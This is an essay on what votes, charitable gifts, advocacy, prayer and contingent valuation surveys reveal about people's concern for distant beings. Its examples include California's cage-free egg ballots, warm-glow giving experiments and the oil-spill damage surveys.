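In 2008, California voted on Proposition 2, which outlawed the small cages that held most laying hens. In *Why don't people vote like they shop*, the economist Jayson Lusk reports that 63 per cent of voters backed the ban at a time when 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs Californians bought came from caged hens. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that cage-free eggs cost $1 more per dozen in American supermarkets, a premium of 56 per cent.

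In 2018, California voted again, this time on Proposition 12, which required cage-free housing for all hens whose eggs were sold in the state, including eggs laid elsewhere. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched votes to supermarket records in 18,837 precincts. On average, 62 per cent of votes were for the measure, while 15 per cent of eggs sold were cage-free, a gap of 47 percentage points.

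Additive values predict such a gap. A hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, about what a Californian eats, so a shopper who switches takes about one hen out of a cage. At the average premium in Woolley's data, $1.06 a dozen, this costs about $26 a year. The law costs the shopper about the same, but by Woolley's estimate it takes 15 to 20 million hens out of cages. Suppose a year outside a cage is worth w dollars to a hen. Leaving aside taste, switching is worthwhile if αw exceeds $26, while voting for the law is worthwhile if αw exceeds about two ten-thousandths of a cent. A shopper whose αw is between those figures buys caged eggs but votes to ban them.

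Vukina and colleagues model the same idea. Each consumer suffers a loss λ for every unit of eggs, such as a dozen, that anybody buys from caged hens. She buys cage-free eggs if λ exceeds the price difference, and supports a ban if λ exceeds the price difference divided by the number of people buying caged eggs. The model implies that the gap should be wider where cage-free eggs cost more, and simple regressions across precincts find this pattern. However, the effect is not statistically significant in one of the two versions that correct for possible bias in the price data. The test is also weak because a higher price discourages people from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reason for voting against cages, so nearly any explanation of the gap predicts the same pattern.

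### What the hens are worth to voters

Woolley also estimates the size of the concern. The first step is to estimate from shop records what Californians would pay for the cage-free label on their own eggs. The median is 11 cents a dozen, about a tenth of the premium. The second is to calculate what the law would cost a buyer of ordinary eggs in each of 19,061 precincts, after subtracting that 11 cents. At average prices, a buyer of about 24 dozen eggs a year would lose roughly $23 annually. The third is to measure how support for the law changes as this loss grows.

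Woolley estimates that raising the annual loss by $10 would reduce support among buyers of ordinary eggs from 50 per cent to about a third. The dissertation's text and table give slightly different estimates, but both imply a drop of about this size. A simple comparison shows no change in support. Woolley argues that this is because places with expensive cage-free eggs also tend to have people who care about hens, so the effects of price and concern cancel out. To separate them, the analysis uses only price differences that come from supermarket chains' stocking habits in other places.

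The median voter then values the law at about $20 a year, of which $2.60 is for the voter's own eggs and $17 is for the change in everyone else's. Woolley also reports that the model predicts 64 per cent support, close to the actual 63 per cent. Because Woolley fitted the model to the results of the same vote, this match is weaker evidence for the model than an accurate prediction of a different vote would be. The $17 estimate depends mainly on the assumption that chains' stocking habits affect votes only through prices, which is hard to verify.

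Divided among 15 to 20 million hens, $17 is about a ten-thousandth of a cent per hen. If a year outside a cage were worth $10 to a hen (an invented figure), α, the median voter's weight for a hen, would be about one in ten million. Either people give each hen a tiny weight, or they do not multiply their concern by the number of hens, in which case additive values describe them badly.

### Other explanations of the gap

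Some shoppers may not have known what they were buying. *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California* (Lusk, 2010) examined sales in San Francisco and Oakland in the months before the 2008 vote. Demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose over time and in response to newspaper articles about the measure, as one would expect if the campaign taught people about cages. But ten years later, after another campaign, most eggs sold in California still came from caged hens, so ignorance can be only part of the explanation.

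Bailey Norwood, another economist who studies the gap, thinks the setting changes what people attend to. In Modern Farmer's *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013), he said that a shopper thinks about saving money, while a voter has an "ethical hat on". He also compared concern for hens to the wish to lose weight, which is real but which people often fail to act on at the gym. If he is right, Ana doesn't give hens a single weight that both her shopping and her voting reveal, and an observer would have to decide which of the two to rely on.

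Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, used real food and real money in a laboratory to study why people would vote to ban a product they had just chosen. Participants first chose a snack, and some of the snacks contained eggs from caged hens. According to Vukina and colleagues, the results gave some support to the idea that shoppers mistake ordinary eggs for cage-free ones, and to a bandwagon effect, in which people conform as they learn what others do. The results did not support the ideas that the votes come from people who don't buy the product, that people vote for a public good, or that they vote to express themselves.

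This is only weak evidence against the public-good explanation. A ban in a laboratory affects a few snacks, whereas Proposition 12 affected millions of hens. In Vukina and colleagues' model, the gap grows with the number of buyers, so a small group should show little of it. Norwood and colleagues asked people in an internet survey about problems such as the treatment of beef cattle. Close to 20 per cent would vote for a law but would not donate their own money, which is how people with small weights should behave. The pattern also appears outside animal welfare. In 1976, Michigan voters approved compulsory deposits on drinks containers by 64 to 36, when less than 15 per cent of the beer containers they bought were returnable. However, a Swedish survey on genetically modified food found no difference between people's wish to avoid it and their willingness to ban it.

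### Votes that express a view

An expressive motive is a wish to voice or affirm a view by an act, whatever the act changes. Let e be what it is worth to Ana to side with the aid programme. In the booth, she supports the candidate if

p(αB + b) + e > 0

The pivotal probability shrinks the first term but does not change e. Suppose that α, Ana's weight for the recipients, is zero. The programme would cost her $500, but her vote raises the chance of paying it by only 1 in 10 million, so supporting the candidate costs her a two-hundredth of a cent on average. If voting for the generous side gives her one cent's worth of pleasure, that pleasure is worth 200 times the expected cost. She would then vote for the candidate even with α at zero, so her vote no longer shows that α is above zero.

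Expressive motives outweigh self-interest more easily than altruism. If Ana gives others' welfare a weight of 0.1, the expected good she does by supporting the candidate is worth $10 to her, so a small urge to protest against taxes would not make her vote the other way. Even if people often vote expressively, then, a vote against the programme is evidence that her weight is below 0.1.

If voters care only about results, the size of the electorate should not affect how anyone votes, because the chance that one vote decides the outcome applies equally to every option. If some voters also like to voice moral views, the moral side should do better as the electorate grows and each vote becomes less likely to decide the outcome. Mahler reports that Feddersen and colleagues showed in 2009 that large elections have this moral bias when some voters hold ethical expressive preferences. Paul and colleagues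 found no support for expressive voting in their egg experiment. The clearest test between the two accounts would keep the stakes fixed and change only the chance that a vote counts.

How to interpret the $17 depends a good deal on why people voted Yes. Woolley assumes that the act of voting Yes gives no satisfaction of its own, and acknowledges that if it does, the figure is an upper limit on what voters would pay for the hens' sake. Voters' response to prices is some evidence about their motives, because a higher egg bill should not have deterred them if they were merely expressing support for hens. But they need not have been trying to affect the result. A voter can also use a ballot to express the opinion that a law is worth its price, much as she might answer a survey question about what she would pay.

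Concern for social image affects the decision to vote and the choice of side differently. Neighbours can ask Ana whether she voted, and she may find it unpleasant to say no or to lie. If avoiding that is worth $10 to her, it covers the whole cost of the trip, and her turnout is no evidence that she cares about strangers. Because the ballot is secret, she has less reason to choose a side for the sake of appearances, though she may still like being able to say truthfully which side she chose.

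### Recording a vote

The table below shows what each of Ana's possible acts implies about how much weight she gives the recipients of the aid. The first column of results applies if she cares only about the outcome. The others apply if she also has a motive worth $1 or $10 for doing what she did.

| What Ana does | Outcome only | Extra motive worth $1 | Extra motive worth $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
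| Goes to the polls to support the programme | α above 0.1 | α above 0.09 | α above 0.0000005 |
| Supports it, once in the booth | α above 0.0000005 | Any α | Any α |
| Opposes it, once in the booth | α below 0.0000005 | α below 0.01 | α below 0.1 |
| Stays at home | α below 0.1 | α below 0.11 | α below 0.2 |

An observer should record a range like these for each vote, along with the motives assumed in calculating it. The range also depends on what Ana thought the programme would do, what she expected to pay, and how likely she thought a tie was. Proposition 12 offers better evidence of such beliefs than most ballots do, because the official guide sent to every registered voter warned that prices would probably rise. It is therefore reasonable to assume that many voters expected to pay more.

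Californians voted on Proposition 12 on the same ballot as several other statewide measures and the election for governor. About 95 per cent of those who voted for governor also voted on Proposition 12. Most had presumably come to vote on something else, so the effort of getting to the polls should not count as evidence of how much they cared about hens.

Suppose an observer thinks Ana is equally likely to care or not care about the recipients. Suppose also that 90 per cent of people who care would support the programme, and that 60 per cent of people who don't care would support it too, because they like to vote for generous causes. Seeing Ana support it then raises the probability that she cares from 50 to 60 per cent. If people who care support it at the same rate whether the weight they give the recipients is 0.001 or 1, her vote gives the observer no reason to favour either figure.

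## What donations, advocacy and prayer show

Donations should be better evidence than votes of how much weight a person gives to distant people, because donors can choose how much to give, to whom and when, while voters choose among a few options. A commenter on Wentworth's post proposed comparing what a person did for each being with the most they could have done. How well this works depends on the donor's income, the options they knew of, and what they believed the money would do.

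### Two gifts of $100

Ana earns $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year. Ben lives off a fortune that brings him $100 every 17 minutes, or about $3 million a year. Each gives $100 to a charity that hands out cash to people who live on $1,000 a year. (Ben and these numbers are invented.)

Suppose that welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar is worth 1/y to someone with an income of y. Suppose too that the charity has so many people to help that every dollar does as much good as the one before. A donor who cares only about results will keep giving until the next dollar costs as much as it is worth to them:

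1/(y − g) = αk/1,000

Here g is the size of the gift, and k is the number of dollars the donor believes reach the recipients per dollar given. Rearranging gives α = 1,000/(k(y − g)).

| Donor and gift | α if the donor believes every dollar arrives | α if the donor believes ten cents in the dollar arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives $100 | 0.0503 | 0.503 |
| Ben gives $100 | 0.000333 | 0.00333 |
| Ben gives $15,000 | 0.000335 | 0.00335 |

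The same $100 donation implies a weight about 150 times as large for Ana as for Ben, because she gave up about 150 times as much welfare to make it. A donor who expects the charity to waste most of the money must care more to give the same amount.

Ana also ranks higher on the effort measure. She gave 0.5 per cent of the most she could have given, and Ben gave 0.003 per cent. But if Ben gave $15,000, his proportional effort would match Ana's, while his weight in the model would rise by only half a per cent. To show the same weight as hers, he would have to give away all but $19,900 of his income.

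Ben probably gives what seems to him a decent amount, since it is hard to believe that a difference of half a per cent in how much he cares decides whether he gives $100 or $15,000. The size of his gift is then poor evidence of how much he cares, and the money he kept may be better evidence. If he considered giving another dollar, believed it would do as much good as the last, and kept it, his weight is at most about one in 3,000.

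Suppose another charity does ten times as much for the same people with each dollar. If Ben knows about it and still keeps his money, the upper limit on his weight falls to about one in 30,000. If he has never heard of it, the limit doesn't change, but the effort measure would still lower his score.

The measure also fails for donors who give where their money does the most good. Suppose Ana gives the same weight to people without clean water as to the prisoners in the distant camp, but her dollar does ten times as much good when she spends it on water. She gives all her money to the water charity, so the measure assigns the prisoners a weight of zero. Her choice shows only that their weight is at most ten times that of the people without water.

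Anscombe's point about acting under a description applies here too. Ana's $100 may be at once a gift to people without clean water, a favour to a colleague who is running a marathon for the charity, and $100 less for AIDS treatment. She may have intended only the favour. An observer can check this if the colleague runs for a donkey sanctuary next year, because a donor who cares mainly about water would lose interest. However, an observer can't tell from gifts whether a donor is acting under the description "helping anyone in need" or "helping anyone in need whom I can reach", because both fit exactly the same gifts. Someone who acts only under the second description may not care at all about people out of reach.

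### Caring about the result or about giving

Ben's reasons for donating a decent amount may have little to do with what the donation achieves. Economists use the term "warm glow" for satisfaction from the act of giving, whatever the gift achieves. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) models donors who have this motive as well as altruism, and mentions guilt, sympathy and social pressure as other motives.

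A pure altruist cares about what she has left to spend, x, and the total the charity receives, G, so her utility is U(x, G). An impure altruist also cares about her own gift, g, so her utility is U(x, G, g). Suppose Ana would give a charity $16, but the government taxes her $6 and passes the money to the charity. If she is a pure altruist, she now gives $10. She and the charity then have what they would have had without the tax, which was the combination she liked best. Her gift has fallen by a dollar for each dollar of tax, an effect called complete crowding out. If she is an impure altruist who enjoys giving, she will cut her gift by less than $6, because paying tax doesn't give her the same enjoyment.

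Andreoni had another reason to doubt that altruism alone explains giving. The pure altruism model predicts that the share of people who contribute will shrink towards zero in a large economy, so it poorly describes support for organisations such as the American Red Cross.

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) shows that a single measurement of crowding out can't reveal how much each motive matters. Someone who doesn't care about the charity's total and always gives away 80 per cent of her income will give 80 cents less if she is taxed $1, so crowding out is 80 per cent. In the paper's model, a donor with $40 who cares four times as much about the total as about her own gift also shows 80 per cent crowding out when others give $10. So does a donor who cares equally about both.

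If a donor cares about the good a gift does and also gets a glow from giving, crowding out should fall as other people give more, because another dollar then does less good but still brings the glow. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this at several levels of giving with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation put up between $4 and $34 for books for the child, and the student decided how much of $40 or $46 to add. The students knew that nobody else was giving the child books. Each made six decisions, and the researchers carried out one, chosen at random.

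The students gave $20.82 on average. When the foundation gave little, shifting a dollar from the student to the foundation lowered the student's gift by 97 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowding out. When the foundation gave more, the same shift lowered it by 82 cents. A researcher who measured only at the lower level would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

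The evidence that crowding out declined is not strong (p = 0.07). The decline is clearer for increases in the foundation's gift that cost the student nothing. An extra dollar then lowered the student's gift by 64 cents at the lower level and about 42 cents at the higher one (p = 0.013 for the difference).

The researchers also fitted their model to each student. They classified 44 per cent as pure altruists, 39 per cent as having both motives, and 9 per cent as giving only for warm glow. For the group as a whole, warm glow made up about 3 per cent of the weight on giving. But the estimates imply that if others had given more than about $62 for the child, only warm glow would affect whether a student with $40 gave another dollar.

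Most charities receive far more than $62, but they also help more than one child. A child may not need a tenth book, but a large charity can usually find another child who has none. If Ana has additive values and believes this, a foundation's gift of a million dollars gives her no reason to cut her own $100. Someone who gives only for the glow wouldn't cut her gift either, but the two would respond differently to a tax that goes to the charity. If the tax took $60 from each, Ana would give $60 less, while a glow giver who always gives half a per cent of her income would give 30 cents less.

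### Giving because someone asked

People sometimes give because refusing is unpleasant. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) tested for this motive at 7,668 homes in towns around Chicago. Solicitors went door to door asking for money for either a respected local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that most residents did not know.

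Some households got no warning of the solicitor's visit, while others found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier that said when the solicitor would come. Some of these flyers had a box to tick to decline the visit. We would expect people who enjoy giving to make sure they are at home, and people who give only because they can't say no to avoid the solicitor.

Without a flyer, about 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered this share by roughly a tenth, and the flyer with a box by about a quarter. The plain flyer had no clear effect on how many households gave, perhaps because some people stayed in to give while others avoided the visit. The box reduced the share who gave by 28 per cent for the hospital and 40 per cent for the research centre, though the fall for the hospital is not statistically significant on its own. Almost all the reduction came from gifts of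 $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online, which people could do without facing a solicitor.

Large gifts did not fall along with small ones, so the flyer probably did not make the charities look less deserving. People who only disliked talking to solicitors could have posted a cheque.

To measure in dollars how much people dislike refusing, DellaVigna and colleagues also offered households up to $10 to answer a survey. People were at home more often when the payment was higher, and the size of that increase shows how much avoiding a visit is worth to them. The researchers estimated that saying no in person cost people the equivalent of $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. They also estimated that three-quarters of households had no altruism towards the charities, and that half of the donors would have preferred no visit.

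Suppose Ana gives $5 at the door and this spares her the whole $3.75. Her concern for the children then has to account for only $1.25, so the lower limit on the weight she gives them falls by three-quarters. If she gave $100, it would fall by less than 4 per cent. Small gifts made in person are therefore weak evidence of concern, as is voting when neighbours will ask about it.

The experiment can't separate concern for the children from warm glow, because both make people glad to give. Households without altruism towards these two charities may still care about sick children, since they may give elsewhere.

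Evren and Minardi (2011) suggest looking at which options people want to have. A person who gives for the warm glow values the freedom to be selfish, even if she doesn't plan to use it. Suppose Ana would give $10 anyway, and her employer offers to deduct it from her pay automatically. If she cares only about the result, she won't mind. If she gives for the warm glow, she will prefer to decide for herself. If she gives because of social pressure, she may pay to avoid being asked.

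### Which of two givers is more altruistic?

Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, define "more altruistic" without using a measure of welfare. They consider a person who makes a choice that affects a recipient and knows what the recipient prefers. Ana is more altruistic than Ben if, whatever the recipient prefers, the recipient likes her choice at least as much as his.

The condition must hold for every possible recipient, including one who does not want the gift. Suppose Ben gives everyone a wool blanket, and Ana gives one only to people who want it. People who want one do equally well with either donor, but those who dislike wool prefer Ana's choice, so she is more altruistic. An observer can therefore learn something about a donor's motives from what the donor does when a gift is unwelcome.

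Dziewulski and Woźny define a person's core preferences as the ones the person follows when the recipient is indifferent. They prove that someone is altruistic exactly when their choices obey the Pareto principle, which here means that they depart from their core preferences only if the recipient wants something different. Under fairly general conditions, a more altruistic person gives more when dividing a sum of money.

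This definition only compares people who have the same options, so it can't rank Ana's $100 against Ben's. It also can't rank people by their concern for the prisoners, because the prisoners have no reason to prefer one of Ana's options to another.

A gift may also reflect concern for someone other than its recipient. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) allows people to value everything that matters to somebody else, including that person's own altruism. Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.4 to whatever matters to her neighbour, and the neighbour gives the prisoners a weight of 0.5. Ana will then act as if she gave the prisoners a weight of 0.2, even if she has no separate concern for them. If the neighbour stops caring about the prisoners, so will she.

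### Advocacy

People who cannot help directly can try to persuade others who can. Suppose Ana spends ten hours a month, worth $100 to her, lobbying her government to press for the prisoners' release. If release would be worth $5 billion to the prisoners in total, and she thinks a month of her work makes it one in a million more likely, the expected benefit is $5,000. Her weight for them is then at least 0.02, if she lobbies only for their sake. If she instead thinks the chance is one in 100 million, the expected benefit is $50 and her weight is at least 2.

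An observer can use polls and past results to estimate the chance that one vote decides an election. Nobody has comparable records for a conversation with a minister's assistant, and an enthusiastic advocate may overestimate what such a conversation achieves. Ana may also enjoy the company at meetings or find it a relief to express her anger.

Some kinds of advocacy take too little effort to reveal much. Signing a petition takes a few seconds, so even someone who gives the beings' welfare a tiny weight might do it. The crowding-out test also doesn't work well for advocacy. If a petition needs a certain number of signatures to have an effect, a pure altruist may work harder as others join in, because her own effort is more likely to matter.

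Even a failed search for a way to help can put a lower limit on Ana's weight. Suppose that five hours of looking cost Ana $50, and that she expects a one in ten chance of finding a way to turn $100 of her money into $2,000 worth of help for the prisoners. Searching is worthwhile for their sake if

0.1 × (2,000α − 100) > 50

which means that α is above 0.3. If she thought the chance of success was one in a thousand, the threshold would be about 25. Her failure to search would then be compatible with caring about the prisoners much more than about herself.

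Records of political donations offer some evidence of how advocacy competes with direct help. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, 2020) used data from the American Red Cross and the US Federal Election Commission, and found that natural disasters abroad, which increase charitable giving, reduce political giving. In a laboratory experiment, information about the importance of charity had the same effect, and information about the importance of political campaigns had the opposite effect.

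Because donors do not choose when disasters happen, the timing helps to show that the need for charity causes the drop in political giving. After an earthquake, people move money from political donations to charity, so an observer who looked only at political donations might wrongly conclude that they had become less concerned about others. But political donations are an imperfect measure of advocacy for distant people, because many donors want lower taxes or better schools at home. The data don't identify whom the political money was meant to help, and they don't measure the hours people spend writing letters or lobbying. They also don't show whether donors responded to the victims' needs or to the appeals that follow a disaster.

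### Prayer

Ana might also pray for the victims of a hurricane. If she believes that prayer helps them, her praying is evidence that she cares about them, just as leaving out food for a ghost can be evidence of caring about the ghost.

Linda Thunström and Shiri Noy studied how much Americans value other people's prayers. They recruited 482 people from North Carolina in the weeks after Hurricane Florence in 2018 and asked about prayers for a personal hardship, according to the AEA RCT Registry's design record, *The value of thoughts and prayers*. The Times of Israel's *Study high value of $7.17 assigned to prayers from a priest* reports that Christians valued a prayer from a Christian stranger at $4.36 on average and one from a priest at $7.17, while secular participants would pay $3.54 to avoid the stranger's prayer and $1.66 to avoid the priest's.

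So prayer can resemble Ben's blankets. By Dziewulski and Woźny's definition, someone who prays for an atheist despite knowing that the atheist objects is not acting altruistically, unless the prayer also serves a preference that matters more to the atheist. Yet the person praying may sincerely want to help. Simon and colleagues distinguish non-paternalistic altruism from paternalistic altruism, which is concern for what happens to others regardless of what those others prefer. An observer has to decide which kind α should measure.

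Thunström also tested whether praying for disaster victims changes how much people give them. In an experiment described in the AEA RCT Registry, all participants read about the situation of victims of Hurricane Harvey, which struck in 2017. One group could then donate to the Red Cross for the victims straight away, and another group prayed first. A further treatment checked whether any effect came just from paying more attention to the victims. BloombergQuint reports that thinking about the victims made no difference to giving, but praying reduced it.

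In *Thoughts and Prayers*, Thunström explains that people believe prayer helps the recipient, so it can substitute for a donation even though it also increases empathy. A later, preregistered experiment also found that such gestures crowded out material help, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Post-Registration Addendum for AEARCTR-0004724* (2025). The researchers then repeated the experiment with extra groups to test whether social norms or a wish to appear virtuous could explain the effect.

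An observer who knew only about the donations would infer that the people who prayed cared less. But if they believed in prayer, they may have cared just as much and thought the victims had already received some help. This would resemble the students' response when the foundation gave more. Or praying may have satisfied their wish to have done something, whether or not they thought it helped the victims. Both explanations predict smaller gifts, so the fall in donations isn't evidence for one over the other.

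### Inferring beliefs and values together

Ana's concern affects her choice only through αε, where ε is now the rise in welfare she expects from an act. An observer who is unsure what she believes can treat α and ε as unknown and update estimates of both together.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Ana cares about the hurricane victims and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that she believes in prayer. People who both care and believe pray for the victims 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else does so 20 per cent of the time, out of habit or for comfort. Seeing Ana pray raises both probabilities from 50 to 73 per cent. If the observer then learns that she believes in prayer, the probability that she cares rises to 82 per cent, but it falls back to 50 per cent if the observer learns that she doesn't.

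What Ana does for herself can help reveal what she believes, because her weight on her own welfare is 1 by definition. Suppose she would pay $4.36 for a stranger's prayer when she is in trouble, and she spends time worth 44 cents praying for a hurricane victim who will never hear about it. If she thinks her own prayers work equally well, and prays only for the victim's sake, her weight for the victim is at least about 0.1. Her true weight may be higher, because part of the $4.36 could be for the comfort of knowing that somebody is praying, which the victim doesn't get.

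This method assumes that Ana acts sensibly on her beliefs, both for herself and for others. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's values from its errors in planning. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. If everything Ana does fits a reward function R and a planner that always picks the best action, it fits −R and a planner that always picks the worst action equally well. Her behaviour also fits every reward function when paired with a planner that produces that same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

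Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such strange combinations can be about as simple as any other explanation of the behaviour. If Ana gives $100 to a charity that wastes it, she may care about the recipients and have chosen badly, or she may have wanted only the warm glow of giving and chosen well. She could even dislike the recipients and be bad at hurting them. To rule that out, the observer has to assume that people usually choose what is better by their own standards. This assumption is reasonable, but the observer cannot get it from the record of Ana's behaviour.

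People's choices are also less reliable evidence of what they want when the effects are far away. If Ana buys a kettle that leaks, she finds out and buys a different one next time, so her later purchases are good evidence of what she wants. If a charity on another continent wastes her $100, she may never hear about it and may keep giving for years.

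## Asking people what distant beings are worth to them

Ana may give to a charity for years without learning that it wastes her money. Researchers can remove that doubt by telling her in a survey what a sum would achieve and asking whether she would pay it. Environmental economists adopted this approach because they faced much the same problem as the assistant on Ana's phone. Many people care about wildlife and places they will never see, but their purchases don't show how much.

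### Values that markets miss

Existence value is what people would give for something to exist or be protected even though they will never use or see it. Economists can learn something about what a lake is worth to an angler from what he spends on petrol and fishing permits. The same method would count someone who stays at home but is glad the lake exists as indifferent, because she spends nothing on it. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, call existence value "passive use value" and repeat a saying among economists that it "leaves no behavioral trace".

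Conservationists once had to disguise such values as practical concerns. Aldo Leopold recalled in *A Sand County Almanac* that when songbirds seemed to be disappearing, ornithologists claimed, on shaky evidence, that insects would eat people up without birds to control them. "The evidence had to be economic in order to be valid," he wrote, in a passage that Banzhaf (2017) quotes in slides on the economist John Krutilla. Krutilla's 1967 paper "Conservation Reconsidered" gave economists a way to recognize these values openly. As Resources for the Future's *"Conservation Reconsidered" Turns 50* (2017) explains, he listed several reasons why people value the environment, including that they enjoy the existence of a unique landscape. He argued that wanting to keep a river wild is as much an economic preference as wanting to dam it, since either choice means giving up the other.

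However, the amount someone would pay to protect otters doesn't by itself give her altruism weight for otters, because she may have reasons to pay other than their welfare. Resources for the Future's *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* suggests that people who never plan to visit a place may want to save it for future generations, or may feel a duty of stewardship. Someone who would pay $50 to protect otters may care about the otters' welfare, may want her grandchildren to be able to watch them, or may want to leave the coast as she found it.

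### A referendum in the living room

Contingent valuation is a survey method that describes a change, such as a protected coastline, and asks what people would pay for it. Billions of dollars came to depend on the method after 24 March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. One estimate put the loss from cancelled recreation there at only about $4 million. If Exxon owed more than that for the harm to nature, it had to be because the Sound mattered to people who never went there.

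Carson, Mitchell and their team spent 18 months designing a survey for the State of Alaska, which was preparing to sue. Each interview took 40 minutes, and the interviewer spent almost half of that explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. The interviewer showed maps and photographs, and said that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds and that scientists thought the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000. The interviewer also said that no bird species was in danger of extinction, because earlier discussion groups had shown that people cared about this. To keep the estimates low, the team left out pictures of oiled birds.

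The interviewer then described a plan in which two Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound for ten years, until all tankers had double hulls. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and every household would pay a one-time tax. So that nobody would feel ashamed to refuse, the interviewer listed some reasons why people might vote against the plan, such as having more important uses for the money. Then the interviewer named a price and asked for a yes or no vote. The team had randomly assigned each household one of four prices, so differences in support between the groups should come from the price rather than from differences between the people in them.

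The share of people voting for the plan was 67 per cent at $10, 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. People who said yes then heard a higher price, and people who said no or were unsure heard a lower one. The two answers gave a range for the most each of the 1,043 respondents would pay, such as $30 to $60.

One way to turn these ranges into an average is to assume that everybody would pay only the bottom of their range:

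| Most the household would pay | Share of households | Counted as | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5 | 28.6% | $0 | $0 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $5 | $0.15 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $10 | $1.50 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $30 | $4.71 |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $60 | $9.42 |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $120 | $15.84 |
| Over $250 | 8.8% | $250 | $22.00 |

The total is about $53.60, and the 9 per cent of households in the last row account for two-fifths of it. Carson and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve, which gave a median of $30 and an average of $97. The median looks low, given that half of the people asked about $60 said yes. The second question probably lowered it, because some people who accept one price may think that a government asking for more will waste the extra.

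The team multiplied the $30 by the number of English-speaking households and reported a loss of $2.8 billion. Using the $53.60 average would have given $4.87 billion. Exxon settled for $1 billion in damages and restitution, and separately spent more than $2 billion on response and restoration.

Not all of this money reflects concern for wildlife out of the respondent's reach. A third of respondents thought they were likely to visit Alaska, and they tended to offer more, though the difference could be chance. Some refusals also expressed blame rather than a lack of concern. About 18 per cent of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the other oil companies should pay for the plan, and they were willing to pay much less than otherwise similar respondents. Adjusting statistically for this protest raises the median from $30 to $37.

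### A larger spill, described in two ways

The US government used the method again after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Economists interviewed 3,656 American adults in person, with a response rate of 48 per cent. They told respondents that another spill would happen within 15 years and described a programme, paid for by a one-time tax, that would prevent its effects.

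This time the team varied the harm as well as the price. Some respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The table gives the share who voted for the programme.

| Harm described | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | 52.2% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
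| Larger set | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

Support falls as the tax rises and is higher for the larger set at every tax. People who voted at random or said yes to everything would not have produced this pattern. The lowest average consistent with the votes is $136 a household for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives the $17.2 billion that *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) reported. BP had already settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources.

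### Do more animals bring more money?

Adding the dolphins, turtles and the rest raised the average by about 12 per cent. Since 1984, the main dispute about contingent valuation has been whether people's answers respond enough to the amount of good on offer. That year, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued at a government workshop that people would pay hardly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than just those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. He thought they were expressing an ideology rather than an economic value.

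William Desvousges and colleagues gave the objection its best-known form. They asked separate groups of shoppers what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl from oil. The amounts hardly differed between groups, a result economists call insensitivity to scope.

This is a serious problem for estimating an altruism weight. Suppose Ana would pay $80 (an invented figure) in all three cases. Dividing by the number of birds gives 4 cents a bird in the first case and 0.04 cents in the last, so the estimate of her weight for a bird depends mostly on which questionnaire she received.

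Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, concluded that the method was unfit for assessing damages. They wanted surveys to pass adding-up tests. If Ana would pay $50 to save one marsh and then $30 to save a second, she should be willing to pay $80 for both. They knew of no survey that had passed. However, a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow had advised the government that such surveys could provide useful information if they followed strict guidelines, most of which the Exxon Valdez team had already met.

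The method's defenders replied that the failures came from bad surveys. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that Kahneman never tested the Ontario result statistically and that his own graph shows people offering about 50 per cent more for all the lakes. Respondents who get a vague description may also take a small good as a symbol of a larger one, or doubt that anyone will deliver it. If a survey offers to buy a habitat that shelters five endangered species but mentions only two, respondents may reasonably assume that the purchase saves all five. Carson counted more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of respondents, as the bird study did, so the critics were wrong to say that such tests were rare. Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, report one that rejected insensitivity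 to scope.

The two sides were partly testing different things. Carson's tests check whether people will pay more for a larger amount of a good. He stresses that economic theory predicts only the direction of the difference, since a person can reasonably care a lot about saving the first marsh and less about the tenth. Predicting the size of the difference requires further assumptions, which he thinks are unlikely to hold for the goods in these surveys. Additive values are one such assumption. If each bird's welfare counts separately, and the payment is small compared with Ana's income, then saving 100 times as many birds should be worth about 100 times as much to her. Survey results can therefore easily pass Carson's tests while showing that additive values describe people badly.

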